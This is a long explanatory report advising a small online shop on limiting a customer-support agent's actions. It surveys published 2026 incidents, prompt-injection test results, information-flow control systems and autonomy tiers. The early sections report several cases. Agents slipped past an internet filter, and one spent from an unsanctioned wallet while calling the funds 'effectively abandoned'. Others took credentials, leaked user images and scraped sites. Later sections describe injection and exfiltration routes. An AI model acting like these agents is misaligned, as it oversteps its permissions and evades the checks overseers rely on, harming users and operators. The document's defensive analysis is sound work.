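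Agents also sent out private images. In at least 53 cases, an agent uploaded an image supplied by a ChatGPT user to an outside service, where it was accessible through an unlisted link, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI had separated the images from their accounts and run them through a privacy filter. OpenAI acknowledged that the users' permission did not cover the uploads, and it has removed most of the images. This case is the closest of these to the shop's. Customers give the shop their addresses for deliveries, which does not make it acceptable for the agent to send them to every tool it can use.

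Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric Security, an outside forensics company, traced OpenAI agents to the websites of 55 organisations between March and 20 September. Most of the data they took was public. The records also showed attempts to create accounts and find exposed configuration files.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At least the text of the query left the environment. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. It responded much more strongly than it had in June, although this breach looks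 smaller.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. A second model graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers correct. OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

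In another case, on 26 June, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. A shop that reconciles its accounts daily would notice a missing refund much sooner, but only if the money came from its own account.

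Reports of hostile agents need separate treatment. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an autonomous agent that tried to obtain cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company, which blocked it. Related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. If a person sent that agent to steal credentials, it stayed within its bounds, and the case would be evidence of the attackers a deployer faces rather than of how often a deployer's own agent misbehaves.

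### Rates measured in tests

Unlike most incident reports, tests have a known number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran agents 122 times with internet access and with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems. With so few runs, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent.

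AISI's figure is roughly 2,000 times the one from Anthropic's review. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted every unsanctioned live action, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, in runs where the model was meant to have no internet access. The gap therefore doesn't show that one company's models are that much safer.

AISI's runs involved no text from an attacker. For prompt injection, the most detailed figures come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs and published in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, each meant to cause irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. It withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting. The test covered Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, in the versions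 available on 17 July 2026.

| Product and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, automated reviewer on | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automated reviewer on | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The difference between the two companies' products is large, and 5.83% represents 42 successful attacks, too many to explain by chance alone. However, Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to all the tested models, but none were tuned against GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer Claude models. The test also replaced both companies' browser extensions with one common connection, which left out any safeguards built into the extensions. OpenAI released a new version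 of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex figure may already be out of date.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or one in 240, if the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success. At higher rates, the chance of seeing no successes, (1 − *p*)^720, falls below 5%. However, ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent. If only the 72 scenarios count as separate evidence, the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 4% across scenarios of this kind.

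A single attack can have a far higher success rate than these averages, as the restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced did. An average over 72 scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how well one email that an attacker has polished will work.

The same announcement contains figures from real use. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A deployer can't convert these percentages into rates for all sessions, because flagged sessions are the suspicious ones and Anthropic doesn't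 give their share of the total. If 1 session in 1,000 were flagged, to take an invented figure, 2.4% of flagged sessions would be about 1 in 42,000 of all sessions.

### Why a deployer can't borrow these rates

The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of harmful actions by agents that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, it lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month. For most incidents, nobody outside the company involved knows how many runs went well, so the count could reflect a high failure rate among few agents or a tiny one among millions.

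The count is also incomplete. In Manifold's ledger, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so the latest months will look safer than they were. Companies that search their records carefully, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, will look worse than companies that don't search. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version, so a deployer can't check whether its own set-up shares the fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training. That access could supply some of the missing denominators.

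Tests record how many times agents were tried, so they can give a rate, but testers choose hard cases. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and every Trajectory Labs scenario contains an attack, whereas most of the shop's emails are about late parcels. The configuration also affects the result. After the breach, OpenAI ran a preliminary experiment with the instructions and surrounding software of its customer products, and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was testing its own agents, but if a change of set-up can matter that much, a rate from another company's set-up is a poor guide.

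Neither Anthropic's one in 23,500 nor AISI's 8.2% gives the shop any basis for a forecast, because replying to a customer is a much shorter and more ordinary task than a cyber exercise. The shop's agent also has a weakness that those exercises largely lacked, since anyone can email it. At an assumed 1,000 replies a day, Anthropic's rate would mean one serious failure about every 24 days, while AISI's would mean 82 a day.

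Even a well-measured rate is unstable when attackers are involved, because they choose the cases, repeat what works and drop what doesn't. If a planted email has a 0.1% chance of fooling the shop's agent, a stranger who sends 1,000 different versions has about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A test from July also cannot include the attacks that people write in October to get round the defences it measured.

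The incidents are more useful for judging severity. They show that an agent can obtain credentials nobody gave it, that one run can affect many outside systems, and that months may pass before anyone notices. The shop can apply these facts to its own inventory. For the file tool, it can use its own permissions and records to work out how many invoices a single session could send and how long a leak would go unnoticed with its present logs. It doesn't need another company's failure rate to do this.

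The shop has to collect its own figures to estimate how likely harm is. It can count every reply, refund and file the agent proposes, have a clerk check a sample, and record how many were harmful. If the clerk checks 1,000 randomly chosen replies and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three leaks a day at 1,000 replies a day. The clerk would have to check about 30,000 replies without finding a leak to lower that limit to one leak every ten days, and even then the figure would hold only for the mix of emails the shop had received so far.

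## Limiting what can leave before anyone is asked

The shop can start removing routes from its inventory without knowing a failure rate. A limit in ordinary software applies to every tool call, whatever prompted it, and takes none of a clerk's time. It makes sense to remove whole capabilities first and then narrow what is left. For the shop, that means removing tools, restricting credentials, cutting off the network, listing permitted destinations, fixing recipients and capping amounts, in that order.

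### Fewer tools and narrower credentials

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions in some of the material. Against an agent with all its tools, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with 20 when a model first removed the tools that the user's request didn't call for. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task needed.

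The shop could copy this by providing the refund tool only when an email is about a refund. Unlike the benchmark's request, which came from a trusted user, the shop's requests come from strangers, and a stranger who wants money will write about a refund. The shop therefore gains most by removing tools that no support task needs, such as one for running commands, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. Removing the file tool would be more disruptive, because a clerk would have to send every invoice.

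Credentials determine how much harm the remaining tools can do. The shop's program could match the sender's email address to a customer and issue a token that opens only that customer's orders, instead of using one account that opens every order. Even if an email then fooled the agent completely, the agent would have no other customer's address to disclose.

This only works if the email really came from that address. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders under DMARC, a standard for detecting forged sender addresses. DMARC doesn't help if somebody has taken over the customer's mailbox. With the narrower token, honest customers who write from a different address than the one they ordered with would also need to log in or wait for a clerk.

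Tokens should also expire quickly. If a token lasts 15 minutes, a copy in a log is useless the next day, but an agent that misbehaves within that time can still use it. It is safer if the model never sees the token. The shop's program can hold it and attach it to each lookup the model requests.

Limits on what an agent can send often miss forgotten credentials. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an experiment on programming agents in which the test software had left four companies' API keys (passwords that programs use) where every agent could read them. In one run, the agent printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key.

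### No network unless the task needs it

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for Codex, is a useful worked design because it starts with the network closed. The cloud version handles a task in this order:

1. During setup, the environment can use the network to install the software a project needs, along with any secrets the developer has configured.
2. The system removes those secrets.
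3. The agent starts work, without internet access unless the developer has enabled it.

On a developer's own computer, the operating system enforces a sandbox that blocks Codex from the network and, in the usual setting, limits its writing to the project folder and temporary files. Within the project, the folder that holds Codex's settings stays read-only, so the agent can't loosen its own rules there.

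GitHub also puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default. GitHub mentions both surprising behaviour from Copilot and malicious instructions, so the firewall is meant to limit overeager actions and mistakes as well as attacks.

In the shop, a closed network would stop the agent from loading a picture from a stranger's server or uploading a file to an unknown site. It wouldn't cover tools that run on someone else's machines, such as a model provider's web search. Any service the agent can still reach is also a possible way out, as the internal software server was in the Hugging Face breach. The shop would mainly lose the agent's ability to open a carrier's tracking page.

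### Permitting listed destinations

If the agent needs some outside sites, a proxy can restrict it to those. The proxy receives all outgoing requests and forwards only the ones its rules permit. Codex's proxy starts with an empty allowlist. An entry for one host permits only that host, and a rule that denies a host always overrides a rule that allows it. The proxy is a separate setting, so a developer who turns on network access but forgets the proxy gives the agent's commands unrestricted access.

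*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses these controls. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff can't override the settings that administrators enforce. Codex can also log each connection that the proxy allows or denies. A similar log would warn the shop early if its support agent tried to reach an unlisted site, which it has little reason to do.

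An allowlist is only as safe as the domains on it, as Salesforce learned when one of its approved domains expired. A listed site may also redirect to another domain, so OpenAI warns against checking only the first one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* adds that developers can also restrict the types of web request, which can stop uploads but not leaks of data written into the web address.

OpenAI argues that strict lists also produce frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train users to click through without thinking. ChatGPT therefore checks a link's full address against an index of addresses that are already public. An independent crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the system has the agent try another site or warns the user before opening the link.

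A web address that was public independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain that conversation's secrets. If planted text makes the agent add a customer's street to a web address, the resulting address will almost certainly not be in the index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related safeguard that checks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

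OpenAI claims only that link checking prevents data from leaking unnoticed through a link's address. A page that passes may still contain planted instructions. The check would also work poorly for the shop, because a photograph a customer uploaded this morning won't be in a public index. The shop would do better to ask for photographs as attachments and load no links.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, goes further by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off other features that connect to outside services, including Agent Mode, live connectors, images in responses and file downloads. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The loss of function is large, and OpenAI considers the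 mode unnecessary for most users.

Willison approves of the design because its restrictions don't depend on an AI model, which an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. That inference seems fair, since OpenAI writes that the industry has not yet fully addressed some risks of network features.

### Fixed recipients and capped amounts

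The shop can eliminate the reply tool's "any email address" entry by removing the recipient field. The model then writes only the text, and the program sends it to the customer whose email opened the case. The refund tool can work the same way, returning money only to the payment method used for the order. The file tool can accept either "invoice" or "return label" and fetch that order's document itself.

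Planted text can no longer redirect a message, a payment or a file to a stranger, but it can still influence the wording of a reply. The agent also loses some useful abilities, such as writing to the carrier about a lost parcel. The shop could restore that ability with a separate tool that can write only to the carrier's claims department.

Caps limit the damage from actions the shop still allows. Suppose the agent may refund up to €50 per order without a clerk's approval. If it handled 1,000 emails in a day and wrongly paid the maximum each time, the shop would lose €50,000. A limit of 20 refunds a day would reduce the worst case to €1,000. The payment system has to count refunds across all copies of the agent, because a per-session limit would reset with every email.

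The daily limit would hurt honest customers on a day when the carrier loses a whole van of parcels. An attacker could also use up the 20 refunds deliberately, leaving everyone else to wait for a clerk. Limits work less well for information, because a single email can disclose a password. A limit of one file per reply would still prevent a mass leak of invoices.

### When an approved recipient gets the wrong data

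An allowlist restricts where an agent can send data, but not what it sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example that even in a sandbox that only permits outgoing email, planted text can still make the agent put sensitive data into a plausible message. In the shop, Ben is approved to receive replies about his own order, but not Anna's address.

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data. One label records who may read the data, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. The method would work like this if the shop's agent had read both Ben's email and Anna's order:

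1. The program labels Anna's order as readable by Anna and the staff, and Ben's email as readable by Ben and the staff.
2. The model reads both. The program can't tell which text influenced the model's output, so it allows only people who may read both sources to read anything the model writes next. Only the staff are in both groups.
3. The model requests a reply to Ben.
4. A rule outside the model compares the reply's label with its destination. Ben isn't on the staff, so the program refuses to send it.

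The rule permits sending data only when every recipient is allowed to read it. A reply to Ben based on his email and his own order would pass, because Ben may read both. The decision doesn't depend on whether the model detected an attack.

The label for trust works similarly. Under a strict policy, the program permits a consequential action, such as a refund, only if nothing untrusted influenced the request. This is a problem for a support agent, because once it reads a customer's email, everything it does counts as untrusted and the program blocks every refund.

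FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a name for the stored text. It can call a separate model, which has no tools, to read the text and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The deployer may then decide that such a limited answer is safe to act on. In the shop, the second model could sort an email into "missing parcel", "address change", "invoice" or "other". Planted text could make it pick the wrong category but couldn't pass a new instruction to the planner.

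Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also separates planning from reading untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model sees the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names or dates from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. An injection can change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

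### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. The results for FIDES show a much larger loss in task performance. The table below compares FIDES with a basic agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| AgentDojo result | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
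|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. But the simple average completion rate across the four task groups falls from about 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss came from the model's difficulty handling hidden text. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old by now, so a current one would probably lose less.

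A better model won't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. A support agent similarly reads a stranger's email and acts on the request. The fixed-form answers would help here, but Costa and colleagues left them out of their test.

The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the test didn't measure what happens when a deployer overlooks an untrusted field. A shop would make this mistake if it labelled its order database as trusted, forgetting that customers write the delivery notes. FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the sequence of tool calls, and an attacker can still corrupt the text of a summary, for example by making it empty.

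CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a plan can fail halfway. The shop's agent might email a customer that a refund is on its way before the policy blocks the refund. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It tests every path through the plan against rules such as "no refund before an order check". If a path breaks a rule, it returns that path so that the model can repair the plan. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it may reject some safe plans. It leaves checks that depend on actual values, such as the amount of a refund, to CaMeL.

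The other gap is in handling agents that keep data between requests. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by extending information-flow control across several queries. If the shop's agent remembered Anna's conversation while answering Ben, her details would need to keep their labels. The shop can avoid the problem by starting each case with an empty context, but it then has to look up the customer's history again.

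### Written instructions and enforced limits

Writing "never send customer data to strangers" in the agent's instructions is much easier than building these controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found a matching built-in control for only about 4–16% of the security rules retrieved, depending on how close the match had to be. The rest relied on the model's interpretation. The search missed about a third of the eligible rules, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

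In October 2026, Dhuri tested written rules alongside an enforced limit. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model) faced four temptations: a forbidden way around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted software package. Each run had a one-page rules file, a neutral file or no file. For the first three temptations, a gate (a filter with no model in it) could block requests on a fixed list.

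Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. Three of those five runs had no file and two had the rules file. In the 60 runs with the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary four times. A scripting error put every run of the first three temptations with the rules file or no file behind the gate, so the experiment can't show whether written rules reduce successful crossings. The gate's perfect score is also less impressive because Dhuri built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance.

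Some evidence suggests that instructions change behaviour. In all five runs of the destructive task without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. Dhuri cites a study by Xu and Wu in which one added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Instructions are worth writing, but a deployer can't count on every model interpreting them the same way.

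Written rules can also make an agent perform worse. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the rules file because it applied one rule more broadly than the tasks required. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. These agents included Google's Gemini CLI, which took part only in the ordinary programming tasks.

Some written rules can be turned into checks. *ContextCov* (2026) presents software that does this automatically. Dhuri reports 88.3% compliance with the software, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Some of its checks still rely on a model's judgement, and 88.3% is too low for a rule about secrets, so the shop should program its most important limits directly. For example, "refund no more than €50" is a single comparison in code, but "be considerate to upset customers" has to remain an instruction.

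### What remains in the shop

The table below applies the restrictions to the shop's inventory. The amounts are assumptions.

| Tool or route | Limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The token opens only the matched customer's orders, without staff notes | Somebody else controls the customer's mailbox |
| Read a customer's email | No links or outside images load | Planted text still reaches the model |
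| Send a reply | Only to the matched customer | False statements or unwanted promises |
| Change a delivery address | Once per order, before shipping | A thief with access to the mailbox diverts the parcel |
| Issue a refund | To the original payment method, up to €50 per order and 20 a day | Small refunds to dishonest customers |
| Send a file | Only the matched order's invoice or label | Somebody else controls the customer's mailbox |
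| Clerk's screen | Plain text, with no outside images | The clerk follows a harmful link |
| Activity log | The program removes names and addresses first | Personal details that the filter misses |
| Model provider | The program sends only the order fields needed | The provider still receives the customer's email |

Most of the protection comes from the narrow token and the fixed recipient together. While the agent handles Ben's email, it has only Ben's data and can write only to Ben, so it can't send him Anna's address even if his email fools it completely. This gives the shop much of the benefit of information-flow control without having to label every piece of data. It works only if the program matches the email to the right customer and nothing carries over from earlier cases.

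Some requests will fall outside the limits, including larger refunds and emails from addresses the shop can't match, but other risky actions will fall within them. A €40 refund for a parcel that did arrive looks the same to the payment system as an honest one, and a thief's address change looks like any other. The shop also can't write a simple rule to decide whether a reply promises something it doesn't want to honour.

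## Sorting actions into autonomy tiers

For every action that these limits still allow, the shop has to decide how closely to involve a clerk. It can use four autonomy tiers:

- Act freely: the agent acts, and the program keeps a log.
- Act and report: the agent acts, and the program tells a clerk soon afterwards.
- Approve first: the agent proposes the action, and nothing happens until a clerk agrees.
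- Reserved for a person: the agent has no tool for the action, so a clerk does it.

### Why the agent as a whole has no tier

If the shop put the whole agent in "approve first", a clerk would have to approve every order lookup, while "act freely" would let refunds go out with nobody watching. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns against using the same oversight for every action for both reasons.

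The same tool can also fall into different tiers depending on how it is used. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) gives the example of an agent that might send email freely in a test environment but need approval to send it from an executive's account. In the shop, the tier for an address change depends on whether the parcel has already left. The shop's program therefore has to determine the tier for each tool call from the tool, its inputs and the state of the order.

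*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes software that classifies tool calls in this way. It puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the most cautious class. A known tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a call moves to a lower class only if its inputs match a narrow rule. The rules have to describe what is safe, because a list of dangerous words will miss some dangerous calls. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

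A deployer can't sort actions into tiers simply by copying the tool maker's description. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makers can attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, a deployer relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required. The labels are also judgements, drafted with help from AI, so a difference doesn't show that the hint was wrong.

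### Six questions for each action

The questions below are in the order in which the shop should ask them.

1. Can anyone undo the action, and if so, who and how fast? Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has a looser standard, under which an action is irreversible only if nothing can compensate for it or the compensation costs too much. By that standard, the shop could make up for a misdirected parcel by sending another.
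2. Does the action cross the trust boundary? If it does, an outsider may already have read the data or spent the money before anyone tries to undo it.
3. How large is the worst loss? The shop should calculate this from the limits its software enforces, such as the €50 cap on refunds.
4. Would anyone notice an error? A customer who receives too small a refund will complain, but one who receives too much probably won't.
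5. Did the user ask for it? In the shop, the customer has to have asked and the policy has to allow it. A refund that nobody requested should go to a clerk, even if it is small.
6. Is the benefit established? If the shop doesn't know whether the time saved is worth more than the errors, it should keep the approval step for now.

An action can usually run without approval if the shop's own staff can fully undo it and it stays inside the trust boundary. For everything else, the size of the worst loss matters most. "Act and report" also requires that the clerk learn of an error in time to reverse it. If parcels leave at three o'clock and the clerk reads the reports at five, a wrong address change is irreversible in practice.

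Reasonable people may answer these questions differently. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more cautious. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The shop should therefore write its assumptions next to each tier, such as "a clerk can restore the old address until 3 p.m."

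### What the published schemes grade

Several proposals use similar-looking levels to grade different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, grades the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the work with it. A consultant advises an agent that does the planning, an approver signs off on consequential actions, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. These roles help in designing how people work with an agent, but the shop can't use them to decide which refunds need approval.

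*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what the company lets it do. A system's capability sets the highest permission it could receive. Reviewers then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company has to redesign the system.

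ExxonMobil keeps two deployed systems one autonomy level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, under supervision because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data. The other only advises engineers on oil wells, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. Separating capability from permission is useful because it helps prevent an agent from being given more freedom just because a better model has come out. However, the scheme grades whole systems, so the shop's agent would get the same level for lookups and refunds.

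*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that whether an action can be undone is separate from whether someone must approve it. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by how the tool works and what a reversal takes in practice. Approval doesn't change that property. If an agent emails the wrong customer, the shop can't recall the message, even if a clerk approved it.

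AWS and Bahidika both grade single actions, which is closest to what the shop needs. AWS has three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve. Bahidika adds a fourth for actions that an agent must not take alone, and suggests these defaults for customer service: an order lookup runs automatically, a templated reply requires a notification, a refund requires approval, and the agent may not modify a legal agreement.

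There is little evidence that such tiers prevent harm. Bahidika applied the scheme to 177 recorded AI incidents and placed 41 in the forbidden tier. But the pilot put every incident with severe harm in that tier based on its outcome. A deployer has to choose a tier before the outcome is known, so the pilot can't show that the scheme would have prevented those incidents.

| Proposal | What it grades | Can an irreversible action run without approval? |
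|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Yes, if the user is only an observer |
| Zheng and colleagues | A system's capability and, separately, its permission | Yes, at the two highest permission levels |
| Safin and Balta | What the agent can do and, separately, how far people are involved | Possible, but hard to justify in regulated work |
| Bahidika | Each action, by stakes and reversibility | Usually no, though non-critical emails need only a notification |
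| AWS | Each action, by impact and reversibility | No |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Each tool call, by how well someone can restore the earlier state | No, under the default settings |

### Whether an irreversible action may run unsupervised

The proposals disagree most about irreversible actions. AWS requires explicit human approval for any high-risk or irreversible action, and IMDA also includes irreversible actions among those that need a human checkpoint. *POLAR* (2026) describes a stricter gate that blocks any tool call that cannot be acceptably reversed. People must specify beforehand which actions reverse which. In a test on airline tasks, average scores improved for four of the six agents. Bookings can usually be cancelled, so the method suits airlines better than the shop, where it would block every reply.

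Zheng and colleagues allow more autonomy at their fourth permission level, where people set the goal and constraints in advance but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. Failures at this level are more likely to come from poor design than from mistakes in carrying it out. The agent can do large amounts of work without waiting for anyone, but the designers have to foresee what could go wrong. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the three lower levels, and neither of their two examples runs at the fourth, so they offer no evidence of how well it works.

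Graduated autonomy is a compromise between these positions. A person approves consequential actions at first, and the deployer relaxes the requirement as the agent proves reliable. Separating capability from permission makes this easier, because the deployer can raise or lower an agent's permission without reassessing its capability. But a good record is only evidence of how often the agent makes errors with ordinary emails, and it doesn't make any single error less harmful.

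The shop could let the agent take an irreversible action without approval when software outside the model keeps the worst loss small and someone would notice a run of errors. Other irreversible actions would need approval. Requiring approval for all of them isn't practical, because a clerk would have to approve every reply. Letting the agent take them all unsupervised is too risky if its good record is the only safeguard. The shop therefore has a reason to narrow its tools before sorting them, since a reply that can contain only the recipient's own data needs less supervision than one that could contain anyone's.

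### Hard cases for "irreversible means approval"

Email is a good test of the rule because experts disagree about whether it is reversible. Bahidika calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible. Safin and Balta rate it as reversible in one of their examples, a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. Whoever receives a misdirected document can correct the mistake. The designers first required approval before each email. They removed that step when the expected number of misdirected documents became low enough, and now only uncertain cases go to an expert.

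Both classifications are reasonable for the emails they describe. A colleague who gets the wrong document can forward it to the right person, and the organisation loses little more than time. If a customer of the shop gets someone else's invoice, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most cautious class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. They are right about reversibility, but sorting by reversibility alone would put a parcel update in the same tier as a leaked customer list.

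Deletion causes the opposite problem, since it sounds final but may be easy to reverse from a backup. If the shop had tested that it could restore old drafts, it could let an agent delete them without approval. However, restoring a backup can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments on text files, someone else edited a file after an agent had, and restoring the copy from before the agent's edit also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions instead kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

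A documented undo command can also fail to restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi first rated saving a change in Git, the software programmers use to track versions of code, as exactly restorable. But when they tested it during an unfinished merge of two versions, the usual undo command didn't bring everything back. These were small tests on invented files, so they don't show how often recovery fails. They are still a good reason for the shop to practise restoring a record before using a backup to justify a lower tier.

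As with tool-chain attacks, steps that are harmless on their own can add up to harm. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and leaks them in 25 small web requests, none of which requires approval. In the shop, a thief with access to a customer's mailbox could have a parcel redirected and then report it missing. The address change and the refund would each be within the limits, but the thief would get the goods and, if the customer's payment account is also compromised, the money.

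Bahidika proposes keeping running totals for each session and raising the tier when they pass a threshold or match a known pattern, but didn't test this. Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler rule on recorded benchmark runs. Under this rule, once an agent has read any data, every call that could send data out needs approval unless all the call's destinations are on an allowlist. They compared this with a rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing.

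| Result on recorded runs | Read/write rule | Rule that tracks the session |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that would have needed approval, out of 29 | 18 | 29 |
| Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

All 11 extra catches came from counting web page fetches as a possible way for data to leave, which fits the earlier evidence about data in web addresses. The improvement added only nine approval requests, but both rules produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run. If the shop's cases were similar, 1,000 emails a day would produce nearly 1,600 requests. The runs also came from an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody approved or refused the requests, so the test shows where a rule would have paused the agent, but not how much harm a reviewer would have prevented.

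A session-based rule would miss the thief in the shop example, because the two emails could arrive a week apart and the agent starts each case with an empty context. The shop would have to keep the history with the order. If an order's address had changed, the shop's program could then send any refund request on it to a clerk, even if small refunds normally went through without approval.

### Making actions reversible

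The shop can sometimes move an action to a lower tier by changing how it happens, for example by having the agent produce a draft. In the general method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it final. Until then, anyone can discard the draft without touching the real record. Some systems support this directly, while others need an extra layer that adds delay. The method protects the shop only if the agent can't take the final step.

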